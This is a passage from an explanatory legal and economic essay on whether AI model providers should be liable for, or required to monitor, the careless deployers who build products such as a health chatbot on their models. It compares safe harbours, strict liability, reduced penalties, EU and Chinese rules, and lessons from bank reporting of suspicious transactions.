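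But if the reviewer flags the app and nobody follows up, the provider has broken the second condition, and the family can use the whole file against it. This is harsh on a provider that flags more than it can handle, but the provider can avoid this by suspending the most dangerous apps first and hiring more people. A lawmaker could also let the provider rank its findings by seriousness, as long as the auditor agrees that the ranking makes sense.

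A rarer fault is harder to catch. If only 3 conversations in 1,000 contain a bad dose, a sample of 200 has a 55% chance of containing none. The provider could meet every condition and miss the problem until a child is hurt. The family would have no claim against the provider over the deployer's instructions, though they could still argue that the model should have refused those instructions. They would need the deployer's insurance to compensate them, which makes the third condition the most important one for victims.

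Insurance would also make the scheme unpopular with small deployers. A start-up that can't afford a policy might move to a provider that doesn't require one, just as the talking bear came back on another company's platform. Deployers with zero data retention would need a different arrangement. The law could let them store their own conversations, provided the auditor and the provider's reviewers could read a sample.

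Even a well-designed safe harbour is worth only as much to a provider as the liability it removes. In the example of the ten injured children, suppose each successful claim costs $1 million and a provider that doesn't monitor loses one case a year. Leaving aside claims over its own model, the provider would join the safe harbour if the programme cost less than the $1 million it expects to pay. If families won only one case in a hundred against providers that didn't monitor, the expected liability would be $100,000, and the provider would refuse any programme that cost more, even if it prevented six of the ten injuries.

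Current American law may be closer to the second case when a provider's deployers are careless, because it is doubtful that the provider has a duty to supervise them. If so, a voluntary safe harbour would attract providers that already monitor for other reasons and give them some reassurance, but it would do little to change how other providers behave.

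## Would a duty to monitor, or liability regardless of control, work better?

Lawmakers could make it more expensive for providers not to monitor, instead of rewarding those that do. They could hold a provider liable for the harm its deployers carelessly cause, regardless of what the provider controlled or knew, or they could require it to monitor and fine it if it doesn't.

### Liability regardless of control

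Suppose the law let the family in the health chatbot example collect from the provider whenever the deployer was at fault. Like the franchisor that was always liable in the four-rule example, the provider would gain nothing by avoiding oversight of the deployer. The family would also get paid even if the deployer was bankrupt.

The rule would also change prices. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a firm should bear the full cost of the wrongs its business produces, so that customers buy its product only if it is worth more to them than that cost. Suppose a small deployer brings the provider a profit of $3,000 a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million injury. The provider expects to pay $5,000 a year in damages, so it has to charge the deployer at least $2,000 more or drop it. If the deployer's app isn't worth another $2,000 a year to anyone, society is better off without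 it.

A provider can't easily tell which deployers are risky. If it charges every health app the same, careful start-ups will pay for the harm careless ones cause, and some will close or never open. It might also refuse small health apps altogether. A hospital chain would keep its access because it has the money to honor a promise to cover the provider's losses. Monitoring would help because a provider that knows how deployers behave can charge careful ones less.

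Deployers may also take less care if somebody else pays for their mistakes, but this effect is probably smaller than it looks. A deployer with no assets already had little to lose, so the rule mainly weakens the incentives of deployers that could have paid, and an indemnity can restore those incentives.

### When strict liability still discourages monitoring

A firm that is liable for every wrong can still lose money by monitoring if its records help to prove the wrongs that monitoring doesn't prevent. In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, a firm's agents commit five wrongs when it doesn't monitor, and the authorities detect one in five. When it monitors, they commit three, and the authorities detect half. The firm therefore expects to pay one fine without monitoring and one and a half with it. Doubling the fine doubles the difference, so a harsher penalty makes the firm even less willing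 to monitor.

Monitoring can also save a firm money, but much less than it saves society. Suppose each wrong does $100,000 of harm, and monitoring reduces the number of wrongs from five to two but raises the share the firm pays for from one in five to one in three. To bear the full cost of its wrongs, a firm that monitors must pay $300,000 each time it is held liable. At that rate, monitoring cuts its expected payments from $300,000 to $200,000. The firm saves $100,000 by preventing $300,000 of harm, so it would reject a monitoring programme that cost $200,000, even though the programme would prevent more harm than it cost.

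A payment of $900,000 for each proven wrong would make the firm's saving from monitoring equal to society's. But a firm that monitored would then expect to pay $600,000 for $200,000 of harm, so it would charge its customers too much or do too little business.

Arlen and Kraakman propose setting a high penalty and reducing it for firms that monitor, investigate and report what they find. In this example, the penalty might be $500,000 for a firm that did none of this and $300,000 for one that did all of it. The firm would monitor, because its expected cost would be $400,000 with monitoring ($200,000 for the programme and $200,000 in penalties) and $500,000 without. Unlike a firm in a safe harbour, it would still pay for all the harm it caused.

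This is harder to arrange in an ordinary injury lawsuit, where damages normally match the victim's loss. A court would have to award punitive damages, or a regulator would have to add a fine. Arlen and Kraakman were writing mainly about deliberate wrongs, and they acknowledge that private suits raise further problems, such as frivolous claims. Someone also has to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman think even a poorly defined duty would lead to some monitoring, while strict liability might lead to none.

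Reducing penalties for companies that report themselves can backfire if penalties are already too low. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) studies companies that profit from breaking the law because enforcement is weak. To persuade such a company to report itself, the authorities have to make reporting more profitable than silence. But a company that expects leniency later has more reason to break the law now. *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs*, a post by the same three on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a programme run by federal prosecutors in New York. It promises no fine and no prosecution to companies that report themselves and cooperate, even if the press has already exposed the misconduct. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer prefer compulsory monitoring and audited reports, which can expose wrongdoing without making it more profitable.

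A model provider could face the same temptation with a fraudulent deployer that buys a lot of usage. If the provider earned $50,000 a month from the fraud and could escape every penalty by eventually reporting it, it would make more money by waiting. Any reduction in the penalty should therefore depend on how quickly the provider reported, and the provider should have to give up the fees.

### Dividing liability between developer and deployer

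Liability need not fall on the provider alone. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares several ways to divide it between the developer of an AI system and its operator, such as a doctor who uses it for diagnosis. In that paper, monitoring means that the operator checks the AI's answers, not that a provider watches a deployer.

In the model, the operator chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one that sometimes injures a third party. The AI recommends one of them. If the AI has accurate information, its recommendation is right, and otherwise it is no better than chance. The operator can pay to check for such errors but won't catch them all. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but the operator can't see how much.

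If the operator is liable, she checks whenever checking is worth the effort. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it doesn't pay for injuries and can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but the operator may follow a recommendation without checking because somebody else will pay if it is wrong. She may also become too cautious. If she cares about her reputation and knows she won't check, she may avoid the AI and choose the safe treatment when the risky one would have been better.

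De Chiara and colleagues illustrate how much this can matter with a numerical example. The risky treatment earns the operator 4, but in 30% of cases it causes 20 in harm to someone else and costs her 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the developer is liable, the operator never checks. If she is liable herself, she checks favourable recommendations when the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range she avoids the risky treatment, and above it she trusts the AI without checking.

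Operator liability can be better than developer liability only if it makes the operator check the AI. Once the AI is accurate enough, checking is no longer worthwhile, and developer liability is better because it still pushes the developer to improve the model. The best rule may therefore change as AI becomes more accurate.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the operator liable unless she checks, in which case the developer pays. This encourages checking, sometimes too much, since she may check only to shift the liability. A court would also need proof that she had checked. A model provider's records wouldn't supply it, because they show what the model answered, not whether, for example, a nurse read the answer before the patient did. Simply splitting the damages has some of the benefits of each rule, but the developer invests less as the operator's share grows.

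In the model, making operators liable would work perfectly if they could see how accurate the AI was, because they would pay more for greater accuracy. Independent accuracy tests could therefore partly replace developer liability. But the model doesn't cover operators who can't pay damages. The health chatbot's owner may be one of them, which is a strong reason to keep the provider liable as well.

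### Rules that apply only to deployers

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how requiring the deployer, but not the provider, to meet a safety standard can make products less safe than having no rule. A regulator might think such a requirement simpler, since the deployer knows what its product is for. The three have since published the research in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company article by one of them.

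The simplest version of the model has one provider and one deployer, who share the revenue from a product. The provider first makes the product safe to some level, and the deployer can then add more safety. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

Suppose the firms face the same costs and split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Then suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach at least 0.49. The provider can stop contributing, because the deployer will meet the requirement alone as long as it still makes a small profit. The provider's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, the deployer's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing, and the product becomes slightly less safe.

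Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. A standard has this effect only if it is below the level the firms would have reached anyway, so a demanding one can't backfire in this way. A standard for both firms can do much better. If the provider must reach 0.50 and the deployer must bring the product to 1.00, the product becomes twice as safe and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms couldn't achieve this by themselves, because the deployer moves last and would save money by doing less than it had promised.

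In this highly simplified model, nobody sues, customers pay more for safer products, and the provider doesn't compete with other providers. Fast Company notes that the research doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. But the mechanism could easily apply to monitoring. If a law required only deployers to check medical answers, a provider could cancel its own checks and cite the deployer's duty.

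### What do existing and proposed laws require?

The European Union already puts some duties on providers after they release a model. The strictest apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model is capable enough to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

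Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, adds a commitment to monitor models after release. Its examples include gathering user feedback, logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and collecting information about breaches of the provider's usage rules. Providers can choose among these methods, so the Code doesn't oblige them to read any particular deployer's traffic.

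The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. A small health app that recommends too much painkiller doesn't fit any of these. If the child suffered serious harm, the provider might have to report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware that its model was involved. Because the deadline depends on awareness, a provider that learned less would have fewer reports to make. To limit this problem, the code calls for providers to make it easier for deployers and users to report incidents to them.

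China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI explicitly cover companies that supply a model through an API, if the service reaches the public in mainland China. When such a company discovers that a user is breaking the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records, and report the matter to the authorities. This duty also depends on discovery, but Article 9 makes the company responsible as a producer of the content, so choosing not to monitor protects it less than it would under a rule based only on knowledge.

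The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it could become liable as a developer. As introduced, the bill doesn't require developers to monitor deployers, but a developer that expected to be liable for foreseeable dangers would have some reason to look for them.

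Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will have to make the original developers reduce the risks that arise when other firms modify their models. They would add duties for the modifying firms only where those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This would avoid regulating thousands of small companies directly, but they warn that it might make developers too restrictive.

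### What happened when banks had to report their customers

For decades, American banks have had to know who their customers are, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones to the government. The law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over these reports, and regulators can fine them for failing to report. A strong monitoring duty for model providers might look similar.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, shows how heavy fines can ruin a reporting system. A bank sees signs that a transaction might be money laundering, but it can't convey everything it knows in a short report, so the government learns mainly whether the bank reported the transaction. If the bank pays a fine for every case it misses and nothing for false alarms, a large enough fine will make it report everything. The government then can't tell from the reports where to look.

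Suppose an AI provider has 10,000 deployers, 100 of them dangerous, and its software correctly classifies 90% of each group. It flags 90 dangerous deployers and 990 harmless ones, so one flag in 12 is correct. Only ten of the 8,920 deployers it doesn't flag are dangerous.

Suppose each report costs the provider $100 and the regulator eventually discovers every dangerous deployer. If the fine for failing to report one is more than $1,200, the provider will report the deployers its software flagged. If the fine is more than $89,200, it will report the others too, because each has about a one in 900 chance of being dangerous and the expected fine for not reporting it is more than $100. The regulator would then receive reports on all 10,000 deployers, of which one in 100 was correct, and would learn nothing from them about which deployers are dangerous.

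Takáts finds that American experience fits the model. Riggs Bank paid $25 million for failing to report suspicious activity, and AmSouth Bank paid $50 million. As fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, banks filed more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering fell and estimates of total money laundered stayed about the same. Regulators complained of "defensive filing", and one bank reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. This evidence isn't conclusive, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, but it does show that more reports don't necessarily lead to more convictions.

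The Italian evidence is more mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks reported more, particularly if the authorities followed up, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) covers 2009 to 2012, after Italy told banks to use more judgment about risk. It concludes that false alarms probably rose while missed cases fell. It also cites earlier work finding that a similar reform reduced over-reporting in the Netherlands but not in the United States.

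So over-reporting isn't inevitable. The Italian inspections suggest that checking how a firm monitors may work better than waiting for a failure and then imposing a huge fine. Takáts recommends lower fines, and perhaps a fee for each report to make banks more selective.

False alarms would do more damage if providers had to suspend suspicious deployers as well as report them, because an unnecessary suspension can close an honest business, while an unnecessary report wastes an investigator's time. Providers' contracts often protect them from claims over suspensions, so providers would pay little for these mistakes. A law that heavily fined providers for missing dangers would therefore also need some penalty for careless suspensions, or deployers with unusual but harmless products would lose their access.

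### Confidential business data

The most obvious objection to compulsory monitoring is that providers would have to look at information their customers want to keep secret. A provider may also compete with its customers, and could learn how to build its own legal app by reading the instructions a customer wrote for a successful one.

Lawmakers could limit the duty to monitor to products that can seriously injure people and require software to do most of the reading. They could make providers delete the records they don't need and forbid them to use the rest for their own products. As in the safe harbour, customers could keep their own records and let reviewers see samples. But reviewers who want to find wrong doses will still have to read some real patients' questions, and somebody could steal or leak whatever the provider or the customer keeps. The gain in safety may justify that risk for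 a chatbot that tells parents how much medicine to give, but it wouldn't for a tool that drafts marketing emails.

A duty on every provider would also remove the commercial penalty for monitoring. When Anthropic began keeping some customers' data in 2026, OpenAI could attract those customers by promising not to. If both had to monitor, neither would lose business to less careful rivals that the law could reach. Neither a safe harbour nor ordinary liability removes the penalty as directly.

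### Providers as private regulators

If a few large providers had to police their customers, they would help decide which businesses could exist. A bank that wrongly closes an account does serious harm, but the customer can usually find another bank. A deployer wrongly cut off by its provider might have fewer alternatives, especially if providers shared their suspicions. Providers could also use safety as an excuse to cut off competitors.

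Much depends on what the duty covers. China requires providers to stop illegal content, including material that threatens state power or national unity, so the duty makes them enforce political censorship. A democratic legislature could confine the duty to serious physical injury, fraud and similar wrongs, which courts already know how to judge. It could also require a provider to give reasons before suspending a deployer, except in an emergency, and to let the deployer appeal quickly to someone outside the company.

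Compulsory monitoring would favour large providers in another way. If a monitoring system costs $10 million a year, a provider with 100,000 customers pays $100 per customer, while one with 1,000 customers pays $10,000. A regulator could let small providers share a system or check only their riskiest customers. Exempting small providers altogether would be a mistake, because dangerous deployers would move to them.

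### Models that anyone can download

A deployer can also avoid monitoring by downloading a model and running it without the original developer. Williams and colleagues note that developers have less oversight of downloadable models, and that other firms can remove the safety training from current models fairly cheaply. One large public library reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others. Monitoring duties that applied only to companies selling access through an API would give developers a reason to release models for download and deployers a reason to use them.

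This limits what a monitoring duty can achieve, but many deployers would still prefer an API. Running a large model takes expensive computers and skilled staff, and a two-person company with a health chatbot may have neither. If it uses a hosting company to run the model, a law could put some of the duty on that host. A company that only rents out machines would know much less about what its customers do with them.

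With liability regardless of control, lawmakers would face a harder choice about whether to cover downloadable models. If they did, a developer could owe damages for products it had no way to monitor, correct or stop. It might never release a model openly again, and researchers and small businesses would lose something valuable. If they didn't, releasing a model openly would become the easiest way to avoid liability. A compromise would make the developer liable for defects in the model it released and require the deployer to carry insurance for everything else. The insurance requirement would apply wherever the model ran, so the health chatbot's owner couldn't avoid it by changing providers or downloading a model.
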